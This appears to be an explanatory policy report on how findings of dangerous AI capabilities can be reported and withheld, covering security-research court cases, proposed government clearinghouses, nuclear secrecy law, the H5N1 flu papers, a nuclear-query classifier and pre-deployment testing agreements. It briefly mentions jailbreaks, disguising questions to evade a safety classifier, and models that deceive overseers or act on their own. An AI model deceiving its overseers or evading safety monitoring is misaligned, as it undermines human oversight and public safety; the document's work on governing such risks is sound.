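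The two courts weighed similar harms and reached opposite results, partly because the researchers had obtained the ciphers differently. For the travel card, they worked from the chip itself. For Megamos, they extracted the cipher from Tango Programmer, a program that locksmiths and others could buy online. The judge thought the program's makers had probably got the cipher improperly and that the researchers should have realised this. He also gave weight to the millions of cars at risk. The researchers replied that the program had been on sale since 2009, so criminals could already extract the cipher the same way.

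That reply is strong on the question of harm, and the injunction did not take the program off the market. It also did not keep the flaw's existence secret, since newspapers reported the case within weeks. It did withhold the technical details for two more years, until the researchers and Volkswagen agreed on a version with one sentence removed, which appeared in August 2015. The cars already on the road were no safer by then, because fixing them would have meant replacing hardware in the keys and the vehicles.

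A finder who tests an AI model through access its developer granted in confidence may be in a position closer to that of the Megamos researchers than that of the travel-card team. The developer can challenge her right to the information before a judge considers the danger to the public.

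## Who could be told: the developer, a government institute or a coordinator

A finder with evidence of a dangerous capability can take it to the developer, to a government institute that tests models, or to a coordinator that passes reports on. Most proposals since 2024 call for the United States to set up a coordinator, partly because the developer or the institute may be unable or unwilling to do enough alone.

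### The developer

The company that runs a model can act on it faster than anyone else. A developer can tighten safeguards, delay a release, limit how often and for what purposes customers use the model, or withdraw it. It can also run the model on behalf of defenders, for instance to search a power company's software for security holes.

The developer also has the most to lose from a report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which Kolt worked on at Google DeepMind, explains why companies hold back. Bad news about a model damages the company's reputation, and a written record of the danger may expose it to lawsuits. A company that reports while its rivals stay silent faces these risks alone. The paper also warns that a legal duty to disclose test results could lead some developers to test less rigorously.

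A company can play down a finding without lying. A test result depends on how hard the testers tried, so the company can say that they gave the model unrealistic help, or that its own test produced a lower score. O'Brien and colleagues found no clear way to settle such a dispute between a company and an evaluator it had hired, and no deadline for anyone to report.

The evaluator could also lose a job or a contract. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues found no whistleblower protections for AI companies' employees or contracted evaluators, many of whom had signed non-disclosure agreements. An unaffiliated researcher is freer to report, but the company may not reply to her. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to accept capability reports through an explicit channel and publish their response times, because a researcher who expects no reply is more likely to post the finding online.

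### A government institute

A government institute can check whether rival developers' models have the same capability. It may also have access to classified information about what attackers are trying to do. Kolt and colleagues say that a government recipient needs to keep secrets, understand the technology, have the authority and resources to respond, and act impartially.

UK AISI and CAISI have technical expertise but limited authority. CAISI, the American institute, began inside NIST, the standards agency, which is not a regulator. That may make companies more willing to talk to it, but it has to rely on persuasion when a developer disagrees. An institute that depends on developers for early access also has a reason not to press them too hard.

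Other parts of a government may want the capability for themselves. American agencies already use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell vendors about software flaws or keep them secret for intelligence work. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the United States could signal that it does not intend to turn a reported capability into a weapon, but other countries would find such a promise hard to check.

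Telling the government also carries legal risks. If a model works out classified nuclear information, the person who prompted it may have broken the Atomic Energy Act or the Espionage Act, though this legal question is new. Checking a finding can be a crime too, for instance if a chemist makes a controlled drug to see whether the model's recipe works.

A company also risks losing its product. Hersman (2026) recounts in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that in June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to take down its Fable 5 model over what the company called a narrow jailbreak. She thinks the episode has left little trust between the government and AI companies, which makes voluntary reports less likely.

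### A clearinghouse for capability reports

O'Brien and colleagues' proposal, Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities, tries to get reports past these obstacles. It responds to four gaps that they identified in 2024:

- **Evaluation.** Tests for dangerous capabilities were unreliable, and experts disagreed about which results should cause alarm. A test built for one company's model did not always work on another's.
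- **Reporting.** Companies and researchers had good reasons to keep quiet.
- **Coordination.** No federal office had the job of collecting reports and passing them to the agencies that needed them.
- **Defence.** No agency clearly owned some of the dangers, such as a model that deceives its overseers or acts on its own.

They leave the first gap to others, though the rest of the system depends on test results that people can trust.

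Under the proposal, Congress would require developers of the most advanced models to report to a central office, the coordinator. Other finders could report voluntarily. The coordinator would judge what kind of danger a report described and send it to a working group of defenders, including agencies and companies. The tentative leads are the Department of Health and Human Services for biological weapons, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for cyberattacks and the National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear weapons. If a capability fell outside every agency's responsibilities, the coordinator would handle it until it found an organization to take over. Reports of a threat of hundreds of deaths would go to the President and the National Security Council.

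A report would name the model and give the results of every dangerous-capability test run on it, the developer's planned countermeasures and the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, because a thief could use them to build a competing model.

The defenders would also need a common scale of urgency. O'Brien and colleagues propose adapting the one CISA uses for software flaws, which sorts flaws by the response they need, from "track" to "act". They acknowledge that words alone may not be enough, because one official might take a "high" danger to mean 10 expected deaths and another 1,000.

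#### The cyber scenario, step by step

In the scenario from the first section, a company finds partway through training that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The proposed system would then respond in four steps.

1. The company reports the finding to the coordinator, which passes it to CISA.
2. CISA checks the result itself, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council. The company meanwhile tightens security around the model and adds safeguards.
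3. The agencies responsible for each sector, such as energy, work with the company and use the model to find holes in infrastructure so that they can be patched.
4. Policymakers impose security requirements on American developers, to make theft harder.

The third step turns an unpatchable capability into a long list of software flaws that vendors can fix through ordinary coordinated disclosure. For this to work, the company has to report when it has the most reason to wait, and CISA needs testing skills that, according to the proposal, the government must still build.

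#### The biological scenario, step by step

O'Brien and colleagues describe the biodesign tool as open source in their summary, but in their worked scenario the developer has not yet released the improved model. After extra training on pathogen data, the model can propose designs for viruses, and more of these designs would work than those from earlier versions. Some might also get past screening at DNA synthesis companies. Forecasts in the scenario suggest that many other groups could build a similar model within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release it openly.

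1. Academic biosecurity researchers testing the tool before release discover the capability and tell the company.
2. If the law requires it, the company tells the coordinator. If there is no such law and the company stays silent, the researchers can use a whistleblower channel.
3. The coordinator alerts the biological working group, whose lead has the finding tested in a Defense Department laboratory. Other agencies work out which pathogens the tool could help produce.
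4. The agencies may ask the developer to restrict the tool to people with an institution and a good reason to use it. They also work with synthesis companies on better screening.
5. The government could push for the tool to attach a signed certificate to each design, recording what the user asked for, so that a synthesis company can look for harmful intent. Another agency explores using the tool to design vaccines.

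This scenario ends without a resolution, and monitoring continues. The restrictions and certificates apply to one developer's tool, and someone else's version could appear within the year without either. The agencies would have gained a few months to improve screening and start on vaccines, which is useful but much less than they could expect in the cyber scenario.

### Which office should run it

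O'Brien and colleagues left the choice of host open. In a shorter memo, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), the same team chose the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. The table gives the main considerations from both documents, updated to reflect the end of Biden's order.

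| Candidate | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Received developers' reports under Biden's order; knows AI chips and the companies that supply computing power | Shared little with other agencies; President Trump has rescinded the order |
| AI Safety Institute, renamed CAISI in 2025 | Expertise in AI safety; companies had less to fear from a body that was not a regulator | Doubts in 2024 about its funding |
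| CISA | Already shares cyber threat information across government and with companies | AI experts do not routinely staff its reporting lines |
| Energy Department's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies | Access to classified test facilities and nuclear expertise | Much smaller than the others |

The best argument for BIS in 2024 was that it already received the reports. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that a new administration might overturn the requirement, and the order lasted only seven months after their memo. BIS still has its expertise, but companies might hesitate to send it findings that export-control law covers, a drawback the memo did not discuss. BIS enforces those controls, and Hersman points out that a company can face civil or criminal penalties for passing on such findings.

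A private coordinator, perhaps modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, would not need a new law and might hire more easily. O'Brien and colleagues still prefer a government office because the reports would affect national security and need strong protection.

### The 2026 case for a fusion centre

Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center for classified information. She would start with biological threats because, she argues, companies and agencies have no established channel for them, while cyber defenders already have ways to share information.

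Under the clearinghouse proposal, companies would report capability findings, suspicious users and dangerous prompts, but not identifiable user logs or trade secrets. In return, the government would tell companies how hostile groups try to acquire weapons, so that companies could design better tests and filters. A company's testers may know that a model can explain a laboratory technique without knowing whether lack of that technique is what stops real groups. The government may know, but the proposal is much less detailed about how that information would reach companies than about what companies would report.

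Hersman expects security clearances to come slowly and cover only a small number of American citizens, although AI companies employ many foreigners. The centre would therefore issue less classified versions of its reports for wider use. She would also bar the government from using the shared information to punish companies, and let companies help govern the centre.

The centre would serve companies and agencies that already deal with each other. Hersman describes no way for an independent researcher to report to the centre, so it could not replace the clearinghouse. The clearinghouse could send the centre reports that need classified analysis.

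### Forms made for flaws

FLARE-AI is an open-source reporting form intended to give independent researchers a place to start. Longpre and colleagues designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. Existing forms ranged from 7 fields at one of OpenAI's channels to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a security database. Only 3 of the 12 systems the team surveyed accepted anonymous reports.

FLARE-AI requires 6 fields and offers up to 30. The finder first reports whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the normal process stops and the system directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other answers determine which questions follow. The finder can then download the report or have the system send it to any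 of dozens of developers, coordinators and databases.

The form accepts hazards as well as vulnerabilities, following a 2025 paper also led by Longpre, so it can be used to report a dangerous capability. The first problem is who receives the report. Suppose a researcher finds that a commercial model can plan and carry out a network intrusion from an ordinary request. She answers no, yes and no to the opening questions and names the model. The system suggests which of the developer's policies the flaw may violate, but perhaps none applies, since customers pay for much the same skill. It then lists recipients, including the developer, security teams, coordinators and incident databases.

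This list is sensible for a jailbreak, because the same trick may work on other companies' models and each company can block it. But each extra recipient of a report about a dangerous capability may make it easier for the wrong person to find out, and some of the databases exist to publish what they receive. The researcher can remove the databases from the list if she knows to do so.

Anyone assessing her report would also want to know the success rate, the tools the testers added and how far a person could get without the model. O'Brien and colleagues' reporting list covers test results more fully, but it also includes the chips used in training, which an outside researcher would rarely know. A form for reporting capabilities should probably have separate versions for developers and outsiders.

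FLARE-AI does not keep the reports, so there is no central store of them to steal. But this means nobody running the system can notice when several researchers have each found part of the same danger. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers try early versions on real flaws, but have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

### Legal protection for the researcher

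A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. Most of the proposals focus on companies. O'Brien and colleagues would exempt companies' trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests and protect reporting companies from liability, as a 2015 law does for companies that share cyber threat information. Hersman wants similar protection and relief from export-control and antitrust rules.

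Longpre and colleagues call safe harbours for good-faith researchers essential, but they do not set out the terms and accept that a reporting form does not settle liability. A developer could promise not to sue a researcher or close her account over honest testing. That would help with a jailbreak, which she might report only to the developer. If she finds a dangerous capability, she may also need to tell a government, so the promise would have to cover that too.

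If a researcher's test produces classified nuclear information, no company can promise that prosecutors will not charge her. Only a change in the law or a clear commitment from the government could protect her. O'Brien and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers from retaliation by employers and clients, which would help a company's own staff and contractors more than an unaffiliated researcher.

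### Over-reporting, leaks and capture

O'Brien and colleagues expected a clearinghouse to receive between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, mostly from 5 to 10 companies. They budgeted $8 million a year for it, including 15 staff. Even 1,000 reports would be about four per working day, which seems manageable. But several of the experts they interviewed also wanted the government to track small improvements, because a danger can build up without any single alarming jump. That would mean many more reports, most of them dull. O'Brien and colleagues cite as a warning the trouble that the CyberTipline, the American service for reporting child sexual abuse material, has had managing its reports.

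O'Brien and colleagues also worry about leaks. They would limit what the coordinator collects, but it would still pass reports on. Their biological working group has a lead and 11 other offices, and they would add up to 5 more members to every group. With all 5 added, if each of the 17 members independently had a 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 16%. At 3% each, it would be about 40%. The 1% and 3% figures are invented, and Manion knew of only a few leaks in 30 years of notifications by his centre. Still, the calculation counts against O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion of sending reports to a whole group at once. The lead could check a finding first and then tell only the offices that had something to do.

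The last danger is capture, where companies come to control the body meant to act on reports about them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest saving time by giving known companies and evaluators an electronic signature that marks their reports as high priority. A stranger's report about a company's model could then wait behind the company's own. Hersman would go further and have companies share the centre's costs, staffing and governance. She has good reasons, since the government needs their experts and cooperation, but a company could then help decide how seriously to take a finding about its own product.

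As a partial remedy, Kolt and colleagues suggest giving independent experts the same safety information that participating developers receive. Another is to require a company's representative to step aside when a report concerns its model. This rule would work for a jailbreak that affects one product. But if several developers' models have the same capability, most of the companies on the board would have to step aside.

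## Withholding dangerous findings: nuclear secrecy law and the H5N1 flu papers

Whoever receives a report of a dangerous capability will have to keep some of it from the public. Under US law, information about nuclear weapons is secret even if a private citizen works it out independently. Officials had no such law in 2011, when two laboratories had made the deadly H5N1 flu virus spread more easily, so they could only ask the scientists and journals to leave out the details.

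### Restricted Data

Unlike most government secrets, nuclear secrets don't depend on an official deciding that a document needs protection and marking it. Congress created a category called Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it when it rewrote the Act in 1954. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* gives the current definition, which covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Unless officials have declassified it or removed it from the category, such information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. Lawyers call it "born classified".

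The law was narrower in Senator Brien McMahon's first draft, in December 1945, which put the free exchange of basic science first and restricted only technical methods. After news broke early in 1946 of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada, his committee replaced the distinction between basic science and technical methods with a single secret category, according to the House Committee on Government Operations report *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Even so, according to a Senate report of the time, other nations could be expected to discover the same facts for themselves, and secrecy would protect the country less with each passing day.

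Before there was a nuclear secrecy law, American physicists agreed among themselves in April 1940 not to publish work that might help Germany build a bomb. Early in 1942 a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, looked through American and British journals and found nothing on nuclear fission and no new work by the field's best-known physicists. He concluded that the Americans were working in secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a uranium bomb project immediately. An AI company that usually publishes its weapons tests could similarly reveal a dangerous finding by leaving them out for one model.

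The law sets no date on which nuclear information stops being secret. *42 U.S.C. § 2162* requires the Energy Department, which took over this role from the Atomic Energy Commission, to continuously review Restricted Data and release whatever can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". Officials can also take weapon design information out of this category while still protecting it as defence information, and can put it back in the interest of national security.

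### The *Progressive* case

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. The government did not claim that he had seen secret papers. On 27 February the managing editor, Samuel Day, sent a copy to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Two days later the department's general counsel telephoned to say that the article contained Restricted Data and asked the magazine not to print it. Officials offered to help rewrite the passages containing it so that the rest could be published. The magazine refused, and on 8 March the government sued.

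In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March against publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that courts should almost never stop a publication in advance. He also thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people, but that it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. He reasoned that a later court could repair the damage to press freedom if he wrongly stopped the article, but nobody could repair a nuclear war that he might help cause by wrongly allowing it.

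This comparison leaves out how likely each mistake was. Almost any serious text about weapons would fail if a judge considered only the worst possible outcome. Warren did find that the article could materially shorten some countries' work, but he had to rely on affidavits from experts who flatly disagreed with each other.

The magazine argued that Morland had only gathered public information. The government replied that public information could become secret once somebody combined it in a dangerous way. Warren largely accepted this. He could not find some of the article's ideas in print elsewhere, and he stressed the skill it had taken to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones and to ask the right questions.

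His point about skill applies even more strongly to a language model, which is trained on much of the public literature and assembles answers on request. Under the government's 1979 theory, such an answer could be Restricted Data even if every part of it were in a library. An injunction could stop a magazine from printing an article, but it would achieve less against a model, which can write the article again for the next person who asks.

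The injunction lasted about six months. In September other newspapers printed the information, and the government dropped its lawsuits, including one against a student newspaper publisher in Berkeley. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records that the appeal was dismissed on 1 October, so no higher court decided whether the government may treat a private citizen's own work as born classified. Morland's article came out in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. In a September 1980 settlement, the government agreed not to prosecute anyone, but the magazine had to pay its own legal costs of about $250,000.

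By suing, the government also publicly confirmed that the article was right. Officials had previously answered "no comment" when asked about such writing, but to win in court they had to explain the danger. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown swore in an affidavit that the article described the general principles correctly. Energy Department officials later told Congress that the Act had worked well. Representative Paul McCloskey replied that it had not suppressed anything, and asked whether its real power lay in the threat of using it. Eric Fygi, the department's deputy general counsel, conceded that this might very well be true.

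The case began when Day told the government what he had and asked for its help. Within two weeks, the government sued him. A writer in the same position today might decide it was safer not to contact the government.

### An evaluator without a clearance

Suppose a contractor is testing a new model for a developer. She asks it questions about nuclear physics, and it replies with what looks like design information for a weapon. Neither she nor anyone she works with has a security clearance, the government's permission to see secret material.

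She needs to reach the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Its staff can compare the answer with the real secrets, which nobody at the developer can do. The NNSA also takes part in TRAINS, an interagency taskforce on testing AI models. If she reports through the clearinghouse that O'Brien and colleagues proposed, its staff should forward her report to the NNSA without collecting the transcript themselves.

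Her first message can safely name the model and the date and say that an answer appeared to concern weapon design, but it should not include the answer. The provision the government used against the magazine forbids anyone to communicate, transmit or disclose Restricted Data "with reason to believe" that somebody will use it to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. A contractor hired to look for weapons information would find it hard to claim that she did not know what she was sending.

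The copies are a more awkward problem, because the answer may already be in her notes, the developer's logs and a cloud company's backups. The government normally lets people hold Restricted Data only if they have a clearance and need it for their work, and only on systems it has approved, so none of those places would qualify. Deleting everything would leave her with no evidence of what the model can do. The sensible course is to stop testing, keep other people out of the files and ask the NNSA what to do with them. If the answer does count as Restricted Data, somebody will eventually ask whether the model's parameters count too, and a developer could not realistically delete those.

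The developer would want to see the answer because it has to fix the problem, but its staff have no clearances either. Even a yes or no from the NNSA could give away a secret. A model may give ten different answers to the same question, nine of them wrong, and an official who confirms the right one saves a weapons programme the work of identifying it. Brown's affidavit gave Morland's article this kind of confirmation, which the "no comment" policy existed to prevent.

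As a result, the contractor may never learn whether her finding was real. She also can't calculate a success rate, because that requires a correct answer key, which would itself be secret. If the NNSA tells the developer that a model is dangerous, the developer has to accept this on trust or find employees who can obtain clearances. By contrast, a company that disagreed with a jailbreak report could try the jailbreak itself.

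### The nuclear classifier

The NNSA and Anthropic have found a partial way around these problems. Under a partnership that began in April 2024, NNSA staff spent a year trying to draw dangerous answers out of Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave the company a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's staff read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

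Secrecy also complicated testing the classifier. The NNSA could not show Anthropic real secrets, and Anthropic did not want to show the government its users' conversations, so they used invented prompts. Anthropic generated more than 300 of them from NNSA examples, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*, and the agency checked that the classifier's labels were right. Anthropic announced the tool in August 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported its accuracy as 96%.

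The classifier detected 94.8% of weapons queries, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of prompts correctly overall. All its errors were missed weapons queries. Since the 5.2% of weapons queries it missed made up 3.8% of the whole test set, nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, and only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 in 100 harmless conversations would still have about a 45% chance of getting through 80 without a mistake.

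Because most real conversations are harmless, even a small error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that people hold 100,000 harmless conversations on nuclear subjects and 20 dangerous ones, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 19 dangerous conversations and 1,000 harmless ones. Something similar happened on a smaller scale when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic identified these false alarms with a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together.

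The classifier also worked in real use, catching deliberately dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. But the company described it as an experimental addition and applied it to only a percentage of Claude's traffic. The published figures come from invented prompts and don't cover someone who knows about the classifier and disguises each question. Anthropic also did not publish what the NNSA's year of testing had found, so outsiders don't know how dangerous the model was without the classifier.

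The arrangement is a clever way to pass on a secret finding, though. Anthropic could act without learning any weapon designs because it only needed to recognise a dangerous conversation. It planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint safety body. The approach offers no protection when a developer ignores the offer, or when people run a model on their own computers, where no company can watch the traffic.

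### The flu experiments

H5N1, or bird flu, rarely infects people, but by May 2012 it had killed 359 of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, according to Government Executive's *One of two nearly censored bird flu papers published* (2012). Almost all of them had caught it from poultry. Health officials wanted to know whether the virus could change enough to spread easily between people.

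Two laboratories, both with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), set out to answer this. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led one at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and Ron Fouchier led the other at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Working separately and by different methods, each produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier submitted his paper to the American journal *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature* in London. Gottron and Shea (2013), in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, point out that NIH learned how sensitive the results were only when the papers were already on their way to the journals.

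In the autumn of 2011 the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. The board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusion that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The health department agreed and passed the advice on, according to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called the request unprecedented.

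The advice was not binding, since the department had no authority over the journals. In 2005 another journal had ignored its objections and published a paper on botulinum toxin, but this time both journals waited. California Healthline's *Government Panel Asks Journals To Omit Details of Avian Flu Research* reported that Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said his journal would probably comply if the government created a way for legitimate researchers to get the missing data. NIH said it was working on one.

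### A channel nobody could build

Flu researchers and health agencies worldwide had some claim to the details because they hoped to watch for the same changes in wild viruses and choose vaccine strains accordingly. Somebody would have had to decide which of them qualified, store the papers securely, and punish anyone who passed them on. Most of these people worked outside the United States and did not answer to its government.

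Experts at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2012 found another obstacle. Under an international agreement, countries that supply flu virus samples expect to share in the benefits of research on them. If the United States shared the results only with people it chose, some of those countries might stop sending samples. The WHO group recommended publishing both papers in full, with a campaign to explain why.

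By agreeing to withhold details, the two teams also lost an exemption from American export controls, according to WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012). The controls cover technical information as well as goods, but exempt basic research that scientists share openly. When the board met again in March, the American and Dutch governments had to issue special licences before the foreign experts could read the papers, and the experts were given only printed copies that they had to return.

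An evaluator who finds that a model gives real help with a pathogen could face the same problem. If she agrees to keep the technical details confidential, she may need a licence to discuss them with a colleague abroad or with a foreign colleague in her own office, because American rules treat both as exports. Gottron and Shea note that a sponsor can check a paper for trade secrets without affecting the exemption, but that a security review before publication removes it. Contracts for testing AI models should say which kind of review the developer wants.

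### The reversal

Kawaoka and Fouchier revised their papers, and the board reconsidered them on 29 and 30 March 2012. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the arguments for and against publishing the revised papers. The majority thought that the papers did not describe a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, so nobody could quickly misuse them. They also thought the data might improve monitoring for new strains, and that withholding it could damage cooperation with other countries. The minority believed that Fouchier's modified virus was about as deadly as the original and that his paper would help someone misuse it in the near term. They also doubted that health agencies could make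 much use of the data soon, because existing monitoring was too slow to catch a fast-moving virus before it was already spreading among people.

The two sides disagreed mainly about what one virus could do. Although all the members had seen the same papers and heard the same classified briefing, a third of them reached the opposite conclusion from the rest. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, later complained to NIH that the review had been flawed, which NIH disputed.

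Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said that by the time of the vote the government had told members it could not share the details with some people and not others. Members who would have chosen restricted access had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing, so the vote was not a finding that secrecy had been unnecessary. Gottron and Shea note that the board never said how much weight it gave each consideration. All the members, including the six, said that the government urgently needed a way to share sensitive research with people who had a legitimate need for it.

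The American government accepted the advice. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) said that the information had clear value to public health and that he had told the journals so. He also noted that the Dutch government was reviewing Fouchier's work separately.

### The Dutch export licence

That review delayed the paper for several more weeks. The Dutch government had not lifted its export controls, and at a meeting in London in early April Fouchier apologised for being unable to discuss his results in detail. He and his lawyers argued that the work was basic research and therefore exempt. He said he had not sent his revised paper to *Science* because the American constitution would then protect the journal's right to publish it, which the Dutch government wanted to prevent.

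The Dutch government granted a licence at the end of April. Unlike the American board, it had the legal power to stop Fouchier from sending his paper abroad. But it had no authority over Kawaoka, who was working on the same question in Wisconsin. Two governments were reviewing very similar information under different rules, and either could have made the other's decision pointless.

### The pause, and publication

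In January 2012, during the dispute, leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days to give officials time to think. The US agencies that funded the work said they would respect the pause. It lasted a year, until forty researchers declared it over in January 2013, as CIDRAP's *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research* reported. A voluntary pause was possible because few laboratories could do the work and many relied on the same funders.

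*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June. The board's advice had delayed them by a little over four months and about six months. *Nature* printed its paper with a risk assessment whose assessors accepted that a highly competent laboratory could use the information immediately, though not to make a complete weapon from the paper alone. *Nature*'s editors could still reject a paper outright, but they announced that for the foreseeable future they would not consider removing key results from papers or sending those results only to selected readers. They could not think of a sensible way to choose the readers and did not believe that university laboratories would keep the material confidential for long.

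The government then tried to make the decision earlier. Under a policy of 28 March 2012, agencies had to look for dangerous results in the work they were funding instead of waiting for a finished paper. NIH checked 785 projects that involved the listed pathogens and toxins and found 10 of real concern, 7 of them on influenza. It agreed on precautions with the researchers in each case. Similarly, a developer could agree with the NNSA before testing starts on where the answers will go and who may read them.

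### What withholding takes

Secrecy law let the government get an injunction against *The Progressive*, but the injunction did not stop other newspapers. The advice on the flu papers had no legal force, and it delayed them only because two journals and two scientists cooperated. Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data, so a tester who finds that a model can help with a pathogen may normally tell the developer everything, subject to her contract and export rules. That makes the problem easier to fix, but it also makes the finding easier to leak. She would also want to tell the Department of Health and Human Services, which received the flu papers and which O'Brien and colleagues suggested as the lead agency for biological weapons. The department has no power to stop her from publishing like the one the Energy Department used in 1979.

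Sharing a secret helps defenders only if the recipients can act on it. NNSA officials and weapons laboratories already have clearances, and Anthropic could act on a list that revealed no weapon designs. Flu monitoring is harder, because the laboratories that watch for dangerous changes in the virus wanted the details that the board thought too dangerous to publish. A biological finding about an AI model could be more like the nuclear case if the developer only needs to recognise dangerous requests. If vaccine makers and DNA synthesis companies also need to know which pathogens the model can help with, somebody will have to create a way to share restricted findings with them, which the government could not do in 2012.

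Someone also has to have the final say over what is withheld. In the nuclear case, the Energy Department decides what is secret, and a private citizen who disagrees has to go to court. Before he issued his injunction, Warren proposed that a panel go through the disputed passages with both sides and report within ten days. The panel would have had two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge, all with clearances. The idea came from the Federation of American Scientists, which had urged an out-of-court settlement, but the two sides did not take it up. Such a panel would suit a developer that disputes an official finding, since neither side would have to trust the other's experts.

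A US advisory board recommended withholding details from the flu papers and the US health department agreed, but the WHO's experts disagreed, the Dutch government required an export licence for one paper, and the journals' editors made the final decision. Researchers at CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, wanted an international committee with binding authority over research on the most dangerous pathogens, and a temporary one under the WHO until countries could agree. They also wanted to keep security officials from controlling the decision, because they saw H5N1 as mostly a public health matter. The committee's proponents admitted that governments would be slow to accept it. Governments would probably be slower still for AI, where the companies are also commercial rivals.

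Neither approach came with an end date. Restricted Data stays secret until an official decides otherwise, and the board's first advice on the flu papers did not say when the withheld details could be published. A fixed review date would help only if officials had to carry out the review. The patent system shows what can happen when review isn't required. Under a 1951 law, the government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, normally for a year at a time. But Congress let existing orders continue without review for as long as President Truman's Korean War emergency lasted, plus six months. That emergency did not formally end for decades, and some orders lasted until March 1979.

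## What pre-deployment testing agreements do with a dangerous finding

Outsiders who examine a model before its release usually work under a pre-deployment testing agreement, a voluntary contract or memorandum that gives them access. The agreement can also settle in advance who may see a finding and who may publish it. Developers have made such agreements with the American and British institutes and with private evaluators such as METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI models can do unaided, and Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deception. Hardly any of the texts are public, so most of what the public knows about them comes from announcements and the reports that testers have been able to publish.

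### The American agreements

In August 2024 the institute now called CAISI signed separate memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to access each company's major new models before and after release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. Later that year the two institutes published joint test results on one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model, so the memoranda did not rule out publication.

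On 5 May 2026 CAISI, as it was then, announced similar deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that every major American developer of frontier models was now taking part, but that CAISI had no permanent legal standing because Congress had not passed any of the bills that would provide it.

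NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the most detail on how the tests work. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

Other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2024 with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. Its members may take part in evaluations and regularly give CAISI feedback. A finding about nuclear weapons can therefore reach people who know what a real weapon design looks like, whereas the contractor in the previous section had to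 arrange that herself.

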